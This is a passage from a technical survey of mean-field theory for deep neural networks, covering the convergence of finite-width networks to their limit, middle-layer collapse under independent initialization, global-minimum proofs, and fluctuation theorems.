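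This is a synchronous coupling in which a pair of labels replaces a particle's starting point. Sznitman's ideal particles are all independent of each other, whereas ideal weights in the same row or column are not. The law of large numbers still applies because each average runs over one index at a time. If we insert the ideal weights into the forward pass of neuron k, the sampling error is

$$\frac1{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_1}w_2(t,C_1(j),C_2(k))\,\sigma\big(w_1(t,C_1(j))\cdot x\big)-h_t(x,C_2(k)).$$

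With $C_2(k)$ fixed, the n₁ terms of the sum depend on separate first-layer labels, so they are independent, and each has expected value $h_t(x,C_2(k))$. The error is therefore of order $1/\sqrt{n_1}$. In the backward pass, the average runs over k with $C_1(j)$ fixed, which gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{n_2}$.

The proof needs these estimates to hold for all neurons and connections at once. If the terms are bounded by R, the probability that an average of n of them differs from its expected value by more than s decays like $\exp(-cns^2/R^2)$ for some constant c > 0. For the sum of up to n² such probabilities to be small, s must be of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, which is why the final bound contains a logarithm.

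Nguyen and Pham compare SGD with the limit through an intermediate system. It has the same number of neurons and the same initial weights as the real network, but its weights follow the exact gradient, averaged over all examples, in continuous time. It differs from the limit only because its width is finite, and from the real network only because SGD takes discrete steps on randomly chosen examples. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the real network and the limit is at most the sum of the intermediate system's distances to each. The intermediate system needs no separate existence proof, because it solves the limit equations on a label space that contains only the sampled labels, with equal probabilities.

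SGD noise adds an error of order √ε to each weight, by the same counting argument as for two-layer networks. Grönwall's inequality then bounds how much the sampling error and the SGD noise grow during training.

### The convergence theorem

Let $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest widths of the hidden layers. For the middle layer of a three-layer network, the root-mean-square distance up to time T is

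$$\Big(\frac1{n_1n_2}\sum_{j,k}\,\sup_{t\le T}\big|W_{kj}(t)-w_2(t,C_1(j),C_2(k))\big|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $W_{kj}(t)$ is the real weight after t/ε steps, rounded down. Let $D_T$ be the largest such distance over all layers of weights and biases. The main theorem of Nguyen and Pham states that

$$D_T\le K\big(n_{\min}^{-\kappa}+\epsilon^{\kappa}\big)\sqrt{\log\big(n_{\max}^2/\delta+e\big)}$$

with probability at least

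$$1-2\delta-KL\,n_{\max}\exp\big(-K\,n_{\min}^{\kappa'}\big).$$

The constant K is unspecified and may differ from place to place, and δ > 0 is arbitrary. The exponents satisfy 0 < κ < 1/2 and 0 < κ′ < 1/52 and do not depend on T or the depth L. The bound holds once $n_{\min}$ is large enough and ε small enough, with thresholds that depend on T and L. The same rate, again up to logarithms, holds for the difference between the network's loss and the limit's loss.

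The theorem requires sub-Gaussian initial weights, a bounded activation, and bounded, Lipschitz derivatives for both the activation and the loss. All layers can train, including the outer ones that Araújo and colleagues had to freeze, and a connection may contribute the ordinary product Wσ(h). The theorem also covers convolutional networks, with filters as the neurons and the number of filters as the width. Signals and weights may be vectors of any dimension, even infinite, without affecting the bound. The hidden layers can have very different widths, because $n_{\max}$ enters the error only through a logarithm.

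A bound on $D_T$ controls most weights but not all of them. In each layer, at most a fraction $D_T^2/s^2$ of the weights can be further than $s$ from their ideal values. If we pick a fixed number of weights at random from a wide network, they are therefore probably all close to their ideal values. They also very likely share no neurons, so they are nearly independent.

If the initial weights beyond the first layer are bounded, the exponent κ improves to 1/2, and the bound applies to every single weight instead of a root-mean-square average. For three layers, Pham and Nguyen prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ no weight differs from its ideal value by more than

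$$e^{K(1+T^K)}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt{n_{\min}}}+\sqrt\epsilon\Big)\sqrt{\log\big(3(T+1)n_{\max}^2/\delta+e\big)}.$$

For unbounded weights, Nguyen and Pham truncate the initial values at a level of order $\sqrt{\log n_{\min}}$ and bound the truncation error separately, which reduces the exponent. They do not compute κ or κ′.

The general theorem proves that the limit is correct but gives no useful guidance on width. With K = L = 1, equal widths n and κ′ at its upper limit of 1/52, the last term in the probability is $n\exp(-n^{1/52})$, which stays above 1 from n = 3 up to about n = 10¹²⁸. The theorem for bounded weights has no such term, though its constant still grows very quickly with T. Much smaller networks seem to suffice in practice. Pham and Nguyen cite Nguyen's earlier experiments, in which about 1,000 neurons per layer were typically enough to show mean-field behaviour.

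### The choice of labels does not matter

A family of initial distributions has many embeddings. If a label u is uniform between 0 and 1, one can replace it with 1 − u and adjust the functions to match, or add a second coordinate that the functions ignore. The limit equations then have formally different solutions, which raises the question of whether they describe the same training.

Nguyen and Pham use the convergence theorem to prove that two neuronal embeddings of the same family of initializations give equivalent limits. If we sample any fixed number of neuron labels in each layer, the entire trajectories of the weights between them have the same joint distribution under both limits. This is because SGD doesn't use the labels, so a very wide network has the same distribution of training histories under either embedding, and both limits approximate this network. The proof assumes that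 both embeddings satisfy the conditions of the theorem and that the family contains arbitrarily wide networks in which $\log n_{\max}$ grows more slowly than any power of $n_{\min}$.

### Labels that are only nearly independent

The labels in a layer can be slightly dependent, as long as, for every function f with absolute value at most 1, knowing the earlier labels changes the expected value of f at the next label by at most $n^{-0.501}$, where n is the width of the layer. The resulting bias in an average over n labels is slightly smaller than the average's random fluctuations, which are of order $n^{-1/2}$. Labels in different layers must still be independent.

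For example, suppose that n neurons receive labels sampled without repetition from a pool of N equally likely ones. Excluding the labels already in use changes the expected value of f by at most 2n/N, so a pool of size $2n^{1.501}$ is sufficient. For n = 1,000, this is about 64,000 labels.

Such a pool solves a problem with independent, identically distributed initial weights. In the Aldous–Hoover formula, these weights come entirely from the noise term $\varepsilon_{kj}$ of each entry, but $w_2^0(c_1,c_2)$ has no such term. An ordinary measurable function of two independent labels can't imitate it. To see this, take two rows and two columns of the matrix and multiply the four entries where they cross. If the entries were independent with mean zero, this product would have expected value zero. For a function of labels, the expected value is

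$$\mathbb E\big[\Gamma(C_2,C_2')^2\big],\qquad \Gamma(c_2,c_2')=\mathbb E_{C_1}\big[w_2^0(C_1,c_2)\,w_2^0(C_1,c_2')\big],$$

with $C_2$ and $C_2'$ the labels of the two rows. It vanishes only if Γ is zero for almost every pair of labels, which forces $w_2^0$ itself to be zero almost everywhere.

Pham (2020) stated in the talk *A general framework for the mean field limit of multilayer neural networks* that independent initial weights nevertheless have an embedding, which must therefore go beyond ordinary functions of this kind. A more concrete construction works for a single width n. Each second-layer label contains a list of N independent random numbers, each first-layer label contains a position in the list, and the weight is the number at that position. If the first-layer neurons all have different positions, the n² weights are exactly independent. However, the label space depends on N,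 and so does the solution of the limit equations.

### Features as labels

Half a year after the first preprint, Fang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling from Features*, proposed labels with a concrete meaning. A neuron's weighted sums on the N fixed training examples form a vector θ with N coordinates, which they call its features. The dimension of this vector does not depend on the network's width. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron's label is its initial features, while a first-layer neuron keeps its incoming weights as its label.

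A neuron with label θ′ must then actually compute θ′ at the start of training. If p is the distribution of the features θ in the layer below, the weight function has to satisfy

$$\int w(\theta,\theta')\,\sigma(\theta)\,p(d\theta)=\theta',$$

with σ acting on each coordinate. During training both the weights and the features move, and Fang and colleagues call the resulting equations neural feature flow.

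They wanted to avoid a degeneracy of independent weights of order one, which make all neurons in a middle layer of the limit compute the same function. So they first draw Gaussian weights with variance proportional to n, which are large enough to give different neurons different features. Weights of this size have no mean-field limit, and they are not functions of the features at their two ends. The second step solves both problems. For each neuron, Fang and colleagues keep the features but replace the incoming weights with the ones that produce the same features and have the smallest sum of squares. Using Lagrange multipliers, one finds

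$$W_{kj}=\sigma(\theta_j)^\top G^{-1}\theta_k',\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma(\theta_j)\,\sigma(\theta_j)^\top.$$

The new weights are of order one. They become a fixed function of the two labels because the N × N matrix G approaches a deterministic limit, which must be invertible.

The features in a layer are not exactly independent, because all neurons in the layer receive the same outputs from the layer below. Fang and colleagues couple the features to independent copies at a distance of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. They prove that under full-batch gradient descent with sufficiently small steps, all weights and features stay within a distance of the same order from their ideal values. The constants depend on N and T in an unspecified way, so the result does not cover data sets that grow with the network. Fang and colleagues listed support for unbounded weights as an advantage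 over the original version of the neuronal embedding, but Nguyen and Pham's later theorem also allows them.

Feature labels also reveal a hidden convexity. Suppose that the features in both layers have densities p and p′, and define $\tilde w(\theta,\theta')=w(\theta,\theta')\,p(\theta)\,p'(\theta')$. The condition on the weight function becomes

$$\int\tilde w(\theta,\theta')\,\sigma(\theta)\,d\theta=p'(\theta')\,\theta',$$

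which is linear in $\tilde w$ and p′ together. With a convex loss and suitable penalties on the weights and densities, the whole training problem is convex in the new variables. Nguyen's formulation, by contrast, was convex only in the distribution of the last hidden layer. As with two-layer networks, convexity alone doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum, and Fang and colleagues left the analysis of training with such penalties to future work.

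### Sampling error without training

In November 2026, Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, used a similar infinite-width construction to study approximation instead of training. A linear layer with inputs $g_j$ becomes an integral over continuous labels,

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nW_{ij}\,g_j\quad\longrightarrow\quad\int W_{uv}\,g_v\,\pi(dv),$$

and a finite layer is again a random sample from the infinite one. Welper treats the function $u\mapsto W_{uv}$ as part of what one samples, so that only a probability distribution remains to be chosen for each layer.

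The question is how much loss the sampling causes if the infinite network has none. Let $n_l$ be the width of layer l. Welper proves that the smallest achievable expected loss is

$$\inf\;\sum_l\frac{B_l^2}{n_l}$$

up to terms of order $n_{\min}^{-2}$, where the infimum runs over all infinite networks with zero loss. The number $B_l^2$, which Welper calls the layer's Barron smoothness when written without the square, is the variance of one sampled neuron's contribution, weighted by the second derivative of the loss with respect to that layer. A layer thus needs more neurons if its contributions vary a lot or if the loss is sensitive to errors in them. For a given infinite network and a fixed total number of neurons, the sum is smallest when each width $n_l$ is proportional to $B_l$.

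## Independent initial weights and the collapse of middle layers, 2020–2026

In practice, people usually draw all the initial weights of a network independently. In a mean-field network with at least four layers, this makes all the neurons in a middle layer compute nearly the same function, however many there are. Araújo and colleagues first noticed this effect and relied on it to formulate their limit. Nguyen and Pham used the neuronal embedding to determine which layers the effect occurs in. They considered the effect undesirable and looked for initial weights that avoid it.

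### A five-layer example

Take a network with five layers of weights, n neurons in each of its four hidden layers, and no biases. The initial weights are independent, and from the second layer on, those in layer l have mean $m_l$. Neuron k in the second hidden layer receives

$$h^{(2)}_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nW^{(2)}_{kj}\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\;\longrightarrow\;m_2\,\mathbb E[\sigma(w\cdot x)]=:H_2(x).$$

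This is the law of large numbers, and the limit does not depend on k. Each neuron has its own incoming weights, but averaging over n of them removes the differences. The later layers then average identical signals:

$$h^{(3)}_l\to H_3=m_3\,\sigma(H_2),\qquad h^{(4)}_i\to H_4=m_4\,\sigma(H_3),\qquad f\to m_5\,\sigma(H_4).$$

The backward pass starts with $g^{(4)}_i=a_i\,\sigma'(H_4)$, which still differs from neuron to neuron because the output weights do. One layer further down, the differences disappear:

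$$g^{(3)}_l=\sigma'(h^{(3)}_l)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nW^{(4)}_{il}\,g^{(4)}_i\;\longrightarrow\;m_4m_5\,\sigma'(H_3)\,\sigma'(H_4)=:G_3(x).$$

A third-layer weight therefore takes the step

$$-\eta\,\ell'\,g^{(3)}_l\,\sigma(h^{(2)}_k)\;\longrightarrow\;-\eta\,\ell'\,G_3(x)\,\sigma(H_2(x)),$$

which is the same for all n² weights in the layer.

Suppose σ is ReLU, the first-layer weights are standard Gaussians, and all later weights have mean 1 and variance 1. For an input of length 1, $H_2$, $H_3$, $H_4$ and f all equal $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$, and $G_3=1$. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, every third-layer weight increases by 0.60 × 0.40 η = 0.24 η. At finite width, the values $h^{(2)}_k$ scatter around their common mean with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 0.07 for 100 neurons and 0.007 for 10,000.

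After this step the weights are no longer independent, but the collapse persists. The shift of $W^{(2)}_{kj}$ depends on $w_j$ and not on k, so the forward average over j is still the same for every k. Similarly, the shift of $W^{(4)}_{il}$ depends on $a_i$ and not on l, so the backward average over i is still the same for every l. The same argument applies at each later step. The third-layer weights keep their initial spread, but only their mean matters in the limit.

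The input therefore also influences everything above the second hidden layer only through the number $H_2(x)$, so the output has the form $F_t(H_2(x))$, where $F_t$ is a function of one variable. For a single output this may be a mild restriction, because $H_2$ is a two-layer network and can approximate many functions. But if the network has ten outputs, one for each class of images, its output vectors all lie on one curve.

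### Which layers collapse

Nguyen and Pham describe the degeneracy as starting at depth four, but their theorem that the weights shift by a common amount requires depth five. With L layers of weights and constant initial biases, the neurons collapse in hidden layers 2 to L − 2, so collapse first occurs at L = 4. A weight matrix shifts by a common amount only if it connects two collapsed layers, which requires L ≥ 5.

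| Layers of weights | Hidden layers in which all neurons compute the same function throughout training | Weight layers with a common shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none |
| 4 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 to 8 | 3 to 8 |

In a four-layer network, the updates to the second-layer weights contain $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ and those to the third-layer weights contain $a_i$, so the entries of each matrix do not all change by the same amount. In a three-layer network, the neurons of the second hidden layer start out alike, but each connects directly to the output, so training separates them according to their output weights $a_k$.

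For sub-Gaussian initial weights, the root-mean-square distance between the neurons' functions and the common function has a bound of the same form as in the general convergence theorem. A common shift also requires that a weight's step not depend on the weight's value. This holds for ordinary networks without regularisation, but a penalty on large weights would shrink each weight in proportion to its size. Random initial biases weaken the collapse because neurons with different biases can compute different functions. The path of a middle-layer weight then depends on its own initial value and the initial biases of the two neurons it connects.

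The proof uses the construction in which each label contains a position in a list of N random numbers. For finite N, the solution of the limit equations does not collapse exactly. Nguyen and Pham proved that it approaches the collapsed dynamics as N grows, with an error of order $N^{-0.499}$.

### Weights with mean zero

The usual initialization schemes draw weights with mean zero. In the example, if $m_2,\dots,m_5$ are all zero and σ(0) = 0, as for tanh, then $H_2$, $H_3$, $H_4$, f and $G_3$ are all zero. The first three layers of weights receive no backward signal, and the last two receive no forward signal. The limit therefore starts at a stationary point and does not train.

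Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021), in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, proved that with independent initial weights and the usual mean-field learning rates, the output of a network with at least four layers of weights converges to zero as the width grows, after any fixed number of SGD steps. The theorem covers smooth activations with σ(0) = 0, such as tanh and GELU, and their experiments show the same behaviour for ReLU. With the sigmoid, for which σ(0) = ½, the first step changes the output, but by the same amount for every input. A three-layer network can start training because the update to a middle-layer weight contains the product $a_k\,\sigma'(0)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, which is generally not zero.

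Giving the weights a nonzero mean removes the stationary point but leads to the collapse, which Hajjar and colleagues rederived by a different method. They also tried averaging over the weights without dividing the biases by n. At initialization, the signals in the middle layers are then just the random biases, and the weight updates depend only weakly on the data. Both variants trained poorly in their image classification experiments.

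### A very large first step

A wide but finite network with mean-zero weights is not exactly at a stationary point. An average over n independent mean-zero weights is of order 1/√n, so each layer weakens the signal by this factor but does not erase it. Hajjar and colleagues compensate by using much larger learning rates in the first step.

For the five-layer network with ReLU, $h^{(2)}$, $h^{(3)}$ and $h^{(4)}$ are of order $n^{-1/2}$, $n^{-1}$ and $n^{-3/2}$. In the backward pass, $g^{(3)}$, $g^{(2)}$ and $g^{(1)}$ have the same respective orders. The derivative of $f$ with respect to a third-layer weight, $g^{(3)}_l\,\sigma(h^{(2)}_k)/n^2$, is therefore of order $n^{-3}$. In the first and last layers, the derivatives are of order $n^{-5/2}$. The first step therefore needs learning rates of order $n^3$ in the middle layers and $n^{5/2}$ in the outer ones, compared with $n^2$ and $n$ in ordinary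 mean-field training. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the rates are larger by a factor of 1,000 in the middle layers and about 32,000 in the outer layers. For a network with $L$ layers of weights, the required rates are of order $n^{(L+1)/2}$ in the middle layers and $n^{L/2}$ in the outer ones.

The large first step amplifies the random differences between neurons until they are of order one. If the step uses a single example, the change in $W^{(3)}_{lk}$ is the product of a number for neuron l and a number for neuron k. The new weights are therefore strongly correlated within rows and columns, and they dominate the initial weights in every later average. No fixed exponents work for both the first and second steps, because the signals no longer shrink from layer to layer after the first. The learning rates must then return to n² and n, or the signals grow without bound as the network widens.

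The theorems assume that the activation is homogeneous of degree p ≥ 2, meaning that scaling its input by λ > 0 multiplies its output by $\lambda^p$. This includes the square of ReLU but not ReLU itself, for which Hajjar and colleagues rely on the calculation above and on experiments. For squared ReLU and five layers, the exponents in the first step are as large as 8.5 and 8. The theorems also allow no biases beyond the first layer. Under these conditions, the output converges to a finite nonzero value after one step and stays finite after two.

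In the limit, this procedure is equivalent to starting with the larger initial weights of μP, which are of order 1/√n in the middle layers, and erasing them after the first step. Keeping these weights also avoids the collapse. The first gradient influences the rest of training unusually strongly, so it was averaged over many examples in the experiments. Neither this procedure nor ordinary μP performed better overall.

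### Reaching a global minimum without convexity

The collapse also prevents the most general proof that deep mean-field networks reach a global minimum. Nguyen and Pham base this proof on the last layer. Let c be the label of a neuron in the last hidden layer, and let h(x, c) be its input when the network receives x. Its output weight changes at the speed

$$\partial_ta(t,c)=-\mathbb E\big[\ell'\,\sigma(h_t(x,c))\big].$$

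Suppose that late in training all these speeds are below some ε in absolute value, and that the functions $h_t(\cdot,c)$ come arbitrarily close to every square-integrable function of x. Then $|\mathbb E[\ell'\,\sigma(g(x))]|\le\varepsilon$ for every square-integrable g. Combinations of the functions σ(g(x)) can approximate any square-integrable function, so as ε tends to zero, the expected value of ℓ′ given x must vanish for almost every x. If the loss is convex, no other prediction does better. If it is not convex, the loss still goes to zero, provided that x determines y and ℓ′ vanishes only where the loss is zero.

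This argument works only if the neurons are diverse. In the collapsed four-layer network, every function $h_t(\cdot,c)$ in the last hidden layer is a multiple of $\sigma(H_2(x))$. The output weights can then stop changing while the prediction is still wrong, if the errors cancel among inputs with the same value of $H_2$.

For two and three layers, independent initial weights provide enough diversity. It suffices that the first-layer weights cover all of $\mathbb R^d$ at every finite time, because the features σ(w·x) can then approximate any function. The argument for three layers uses the speeds of the middle-layer weights in place of those of the output weights. The initial weights cover $\mathbb R^d$ by assumption, as Gaussian weights do. To show that training leaves no gaps, Nguyen and Pham follow the map from a neuron's initial weights to its weights at time t. This map is continuous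 and moves every point by at most a bounded distance, so it extends to the sphere formed by adding a point at infinity to $\mathbb R^d$. If it missed a point, one could continuously deform the identity map of the sphere into a constant map, which is impossible.

As in the general convergence theorem, the initial weights must be sub-Gaussian, and the hidden activations and ℓ′ must be bounded. The bound on ℓ′ allows the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, but not the ordinary squared error. For three layers with trained output weights, the loss must also start below that of a network that always outputs zero. Since the loss never increases in the mean-field limit, the output weights then cannot all converge to zero. With tanh activations and mean-zero initial weights, the two losses are equal at the start, so this version of the theorem does not apply,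 but the version with fixed output weights does.

### Correlated initial weights

Pham and Nguyen's *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks* extended the argument to any depth by starting with correlated weights. It treats a middle-layer neuron's incoming weights as a function of the labels in the layer below, and its outgoing weights as a function of the labels in the layer above. Its condition, bidirectional diversity, is that for any square-integrable functions u and v, and any degree of closeness, a neuron has positive probability of having both incoming weights that close to u and outgoing weights that close to v. For neurons in the first hidden layer, a vector in $\mathbb R^d$ replaces u.

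Independent weights do not satisfy this condition. For example, let u be +1 on half of the labels below and −1 on the other half. A neuron with n independent incoming weights has nearly the same average weight from both halves, so with high probability its weights are not close to u.

Training preserves bidirectional diversity at every finite time. The limit trajectory of the whole network determines a differential equation for each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. This equation can also be solved backwards in time, so every pair (u, v) at time T comes from some pair at time zero. By continuity, neurons that start close enough to that initial pair end up near (u, v), and the initial condition guarantees that such neurons exist. The final step of the proof uses only the diversity of the incoming weights, but Pham and Nguyen have to track both sets of weights because the motion of a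 neuron's incoming weights depends on its outgoing ones.

It remains to show that diverse weights produce diverse functions. The first-layer features can approximate any function of x. Since the incoming weights in the next layer are also diverse, its neurons' inputs come close to every square-integrable function. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the last hidden one, for any bounded, continuous activation that is not constant.

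### The assumption that training converges

These theorems assume that training converges. In the version for any depth, each layer's weights must approach limits $\bar w_i$ in the sense that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\,|w_i(t)-\bar w_i|\prod_{j>i}|\bar w_j|\,\Big]\to0,$$

where the product runs over the weights on a path from layer i to the output. The product appears because later layers multiply any error in layer i. The speeds of the output weights must also go to zero uniformly over all neurons.

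Uniformity is necessary because diversity may disappear as time goes to infinity. A successful network may end up using only a few distinct features, so its final weights no longer cover the whole space. Nguyen and Pham therefore apply the approximation argument at finite times, when every feature is still present, and then let time go to infinity.

The uniform condition is hard to check in advance, but Nguyen and Pham show that the speeds must go to zero uniformly if the loss converges to its global minimum and grows without bound for large predictions. They also give a version that replaces uniformity with a regularity condition on the final error, similar to the one Chizat and Bach used for two layers. This condition is also hard to verify, and the weights must still converge.

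For finite networks, the theorems apply only if the step size goes to zero first, then the width to infinity, and finally the time to infinity. They do not give the width or training time needed to reach a given loss.

### Changing the architecture or freezing a layer

Fang and colleagues avoid the bottleneck with a skip connection that carries the first layer's output directly to the second-to-last layer. As Nguyen and Pham explain, the first layer's diversity then reaches the end of the network without passing through the middle. The proof that training this architecture reaches a global minimum assumes a convex loss.

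In *A Functional-Space Mean-Field Theory of Partially-Trained Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna (2026) leave the first layer at its initial values. They represent neurons as points in a space of functions and describe training as a gradient flow in that space. Under suitable assumptions, they prove that the training loss decays exponentially, whereas Nguyen and Pham assume convergence and obtain no rate.

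A calculation for squared error shows how a frozen first layer can help. Training the middle layer of a three-layer network changes the output through the kernel

$$K_t(x,x')=\Big(\frac1n\sum_ka_k^2\,\sigma'(h_k(x))\,\sigma'(h_k(x'))\Big)\,Q(x,x'),\qquad Q(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x').$$

Q stays constant because the first layer does not change. On N training examples, Q is an N × N matrix. Let λ be its smallest eigenvalue divided by N, and let p be a lower bound on the average of $a_k^2\,\sigma'(h_k(x))^2$ over the neurons, valid for every example. A theorem of Schur on entrywise products of matrices implies that the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ is at least pλN, so the loss decays at least as fast as $e^{-2p\lambda t}$. The functions computed by the neurons of the second hidden layer can still change during training. Chen and colleagues find feature learning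 in two scaling regimes and bound the complexity of the functions that such training can produce.

### A proof from the second law of thermodynamics

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent proof for deep networks of finite width that needs neither correlated weights nor an assumption of convergence. The initial weights are independent Gaussians, scaled so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. In the standard parameterization, the hidden-layer weights are then of order 1/√n, whereas mean-field scaling uses weights of order one with an additional factor 1/n.

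Their training rule also differs. Each weight follows the gradient in continuous time and receives independent Gaussian noise with temperature 1/β. A penalty on the squared weights, matched to the initial distribution, pulls them towards zero. The process therefore has a known stationary distribution, whose density relative to the initial distribution $p_0$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta R}$, where R is the training loss.

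According to the second law of thermodynamics, such a process never moves further from equilibrium, if one measures the distance by relative entropy or a similar quantity. Tsipory and colleagues deduce that an event with probability q at the start has, at every later time t, a probability of at most

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{p_0}\,e^{2(\alpha-1)\beta R}\Big)^{1/(2\alpha)}\,q^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha>1.$$

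The bound does not grow with time, unlike bounds from Grönwall's inequality. To keep the first factor of order one at low temperature, α − 1 must be of order 1/β, which leaves a bound of roughly $q^{1/\beta}$. The event therefore stays rare only if q is exponentially small in β.

Here the event is that the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue, which controls how fast the loss falls, becomes too small. The probability of this event at initialization decreases exponentially with the width, so the width must grow at least in proportion to β. The theorem also requires β to be at least of order N/λ₁, where N is the number of training examples and λ₁ > 0 measures how distinguishable the inputs are. Together, these conditions require a width of order (N/λ₁)², up to logarithmic factors. If λ₁ is of order one, training on 1,000 examples requires about a million neurons per layer, ignoring constant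 factors.

Under these conditions the expected loss decays exponentially to a positive floor, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature. Lowering the temperature reduces the part of the floor due to noise, but requires a wider network. Tsipory and colleagues prove convergence to zero loss only for shallow networks, and only when the noise is eventually switched off. The other assumptions are squared error, constant depth, inputs of equal length, bounded targets, and a smooth activation that vanishes at zero and is bounded at least in the last hidden layer.

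The theorem bounds the expected loss but does not describe a limiting trajectory or show that any weights become independent. Unlike many earlier tangent-kernel proofs, its proof does not require the weights to stay near their initial values. In experiments with the standard parameterization, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights moved away from their initial values, so training was not confined to the kernel regime.

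## Fluctuations and long training times, 2019–2026

The early convergence theorems bound a finite network's deviation from the limit by a quantity of order $e^{CT}/\sqrt n$ after a training time T. This bound becomes uninformative once T is of order log n, and it doesn't give the deviation's typical size or distribution. Later work found the distribution for large n, and removed the exponential factor under additional assumptions.

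### The central limit theorem for two-layer networks

Magnify the deviation of the empirical measure from its limit by √n:

$$\eta_t=\sqrt n\,(\hat\mu_t-\mu_t).$$

At the start the neurons are independent, so by the ordinary central limit theorem ∫q dη₀ is approximately Gaussian, with variance Var q(θ₁), for any function q for which this variance is finite. To see what training does to η, insert $\hat\mu_t=\mu_t+\eta_t/\sqrt n$ into the continuity equation and collect the terms of order 1/√n:

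$$\partial_t\eta_t=\mathrm{div}\big(\eta_t\nabla\Psi(\cdot;\mu_t)\big)+\mathrm{div}\Big(\mu_t\nabla\!\int U(\cdot,\theta')\,\eta_t(d\theta')\Big).$$

The first term carries the existing deviation along the limiting flow. The second describes how all neurons respond to the deviation's effect on the network's output. Because the equation is linear, a deviation that starts Gaussian stays Gaussian.

This calculation assumes exact gradients. With steps of order 1/n, the random errors of SGD add up to about 1/√n over a unit of time, the same order as the sampling error in the initial weights. SGD noise therefore vanishes in the mean-field limit but still contributes to the fluctuations around it.

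The earlier example of n scalars with average m and target 1 shows both sources. Suppose that each step uses a fresh noisy target y with mean 1 and variance s², and moves every scalar by (y − m)/n. For large n, the variance of √n times the deviation of m is then

$$e^{-2t}+\frac{s^2}{2}\big(1-e^{-2t}\big).$$

The randomness of the starting values fades, and the randomness of the examples takes its place.

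Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved a central limit theorem for two-layer networks trained by SGD, using a compactness argument that gives no convergence rate. Descours, Guillin and co-authors later found the distribution of the limiting process explicitly. The variance of this process has one part that comes from the initial weights and another that accumulates over training and is inversely proportional to the batch size.

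The fluctuation η does not converge as a measure. The empirical measure consists of n point masses, so its total variation distance from a smooth density does not shrink as n grows, and multiplying the difference by √n makes it grow without bound. Only the integrals of smooth functions against η converge. The proofs therefore treat η as a linear functional on functions with many derivatives, and the number required increases with the number of weights per neuron.

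### From averages to losses and other observables

The training loss is not an average over neurons, and neither are many other quantities of interest. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, from October 2026, extends the central limit theorem to any finite list Φ of quantities that depend differentiably on the empirical measure, in the function space just described. The tool is the delta method of statistics, which replaces Φ by its linear approximation at the limit:

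$$\sqrt n\,\big(\Phi(\hat\mu_t)-\Phi(\mu_t)\big)\;\longrightarrow\;D\Phi(\mu_t)\,\eta_t.$$

In the scalar example without target noise, the loss is ½(1 − m)², and its derivative with respect to m at the limit is $-e^{-t}$. The magnified deviation of m has variance $e^{-2t}$, so the magnified deviation of the loss has variance $e^{-4t}$. At a minimum of the loss, the derivative is zero and the remaining fluctuations in the loss are of order 1/n instead of 1/√n.

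The paper applies this to a network that learns a temperature field from measurements. One can estimate the material's thermal diffusivity by finding the multiple of the network's second spatial derivatives that best fits its time derivative. The theorem gives a Gaussian error for this estimate. A second theorem gives a condition for computing one quantity from others, at least locally. Every small change of the measure that leaves the observed quantities unchanged must also leave the desired one unchanged. This criterion is exact if the number of independent directions that the observations detect is constant near the measure.

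### How randomness passes between layers

Pham and Nguyen (2021), in *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks*, used the neuronal embedding to extend the central limit theorem to networks of any depth. They compared the real network and its limit with a third network, which has the same sampled labels as the real one but always has the ideal weights for those labels. The third network deviates from the limit only because of sampling, and the remaining difference between it and the real network comes from training.

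For a three-layer network, let $\tilde f$ be the output of this intermediate network. Then $\sqrt n(\tilde f_t(x)-f_t(x))$ becomes Gaussian, and a first-order expansion in the two sets of labels gives its variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{C_2}\big[w_3(C_2)\,\sigma(h(x,C_2))\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{C_1}\big[b(x,C_1)\,\sigma(w_1(C_1)\cdot x)\big],$$

$$b(x,c_1)=\mathbb E_{C_2}\big[w_2(c_1,C_2)\,g^{(2)}(x,C_2)\big].$$

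The first term comes from sampling the second hidden layer, and the second term comes from sampling the first hidden layer. All second-layer neurons average over the same n first-layer neurons, so their errors are correlated and the next average does not remove them. The factor b measures how strongly the output responds to a first-layer neuron. The recursion in the main text of Pham and Nguyen instead averages the separate variances of the second-layer neurons, which in general gives only an upper bound because errors of opposite sign can cancel. In a deeper network, each hidden layer adds a term of this kind, and the backward pass accumulates sampling errors in the other direction.

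For the training part, let $R_i$ be the limit of √n times the difference between a real weight in layer i and its ideal value. Write G and $G_i$ for the limits of the magnified sampling errors of the output and of its derivative with respect to that weight, with the width factors removed from all derivatives. Then

$$\partial_tR_i=-\mathbb E\Big[\ell''\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\Big(G+\sum_r\mathbb E_C\Big[R_r\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_r}\Big]\Big)\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\ell'\Big(\sum_r\mathbb E_C\Big[R_r\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial w_r\,\partial w_i}\Big]+G_i\Big)\Big],$$

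where r runs over all layers. Every coefficient comes from the deterministic limit, so the equations are linear in R and G, and R is Gaussian because G is. Deviations in every layer drive those in layer i. The magnified deviation of the trained output is

$$\hat G=G+\sum_r\mathbb E_C\Big[R_r\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_r}\Big].$$

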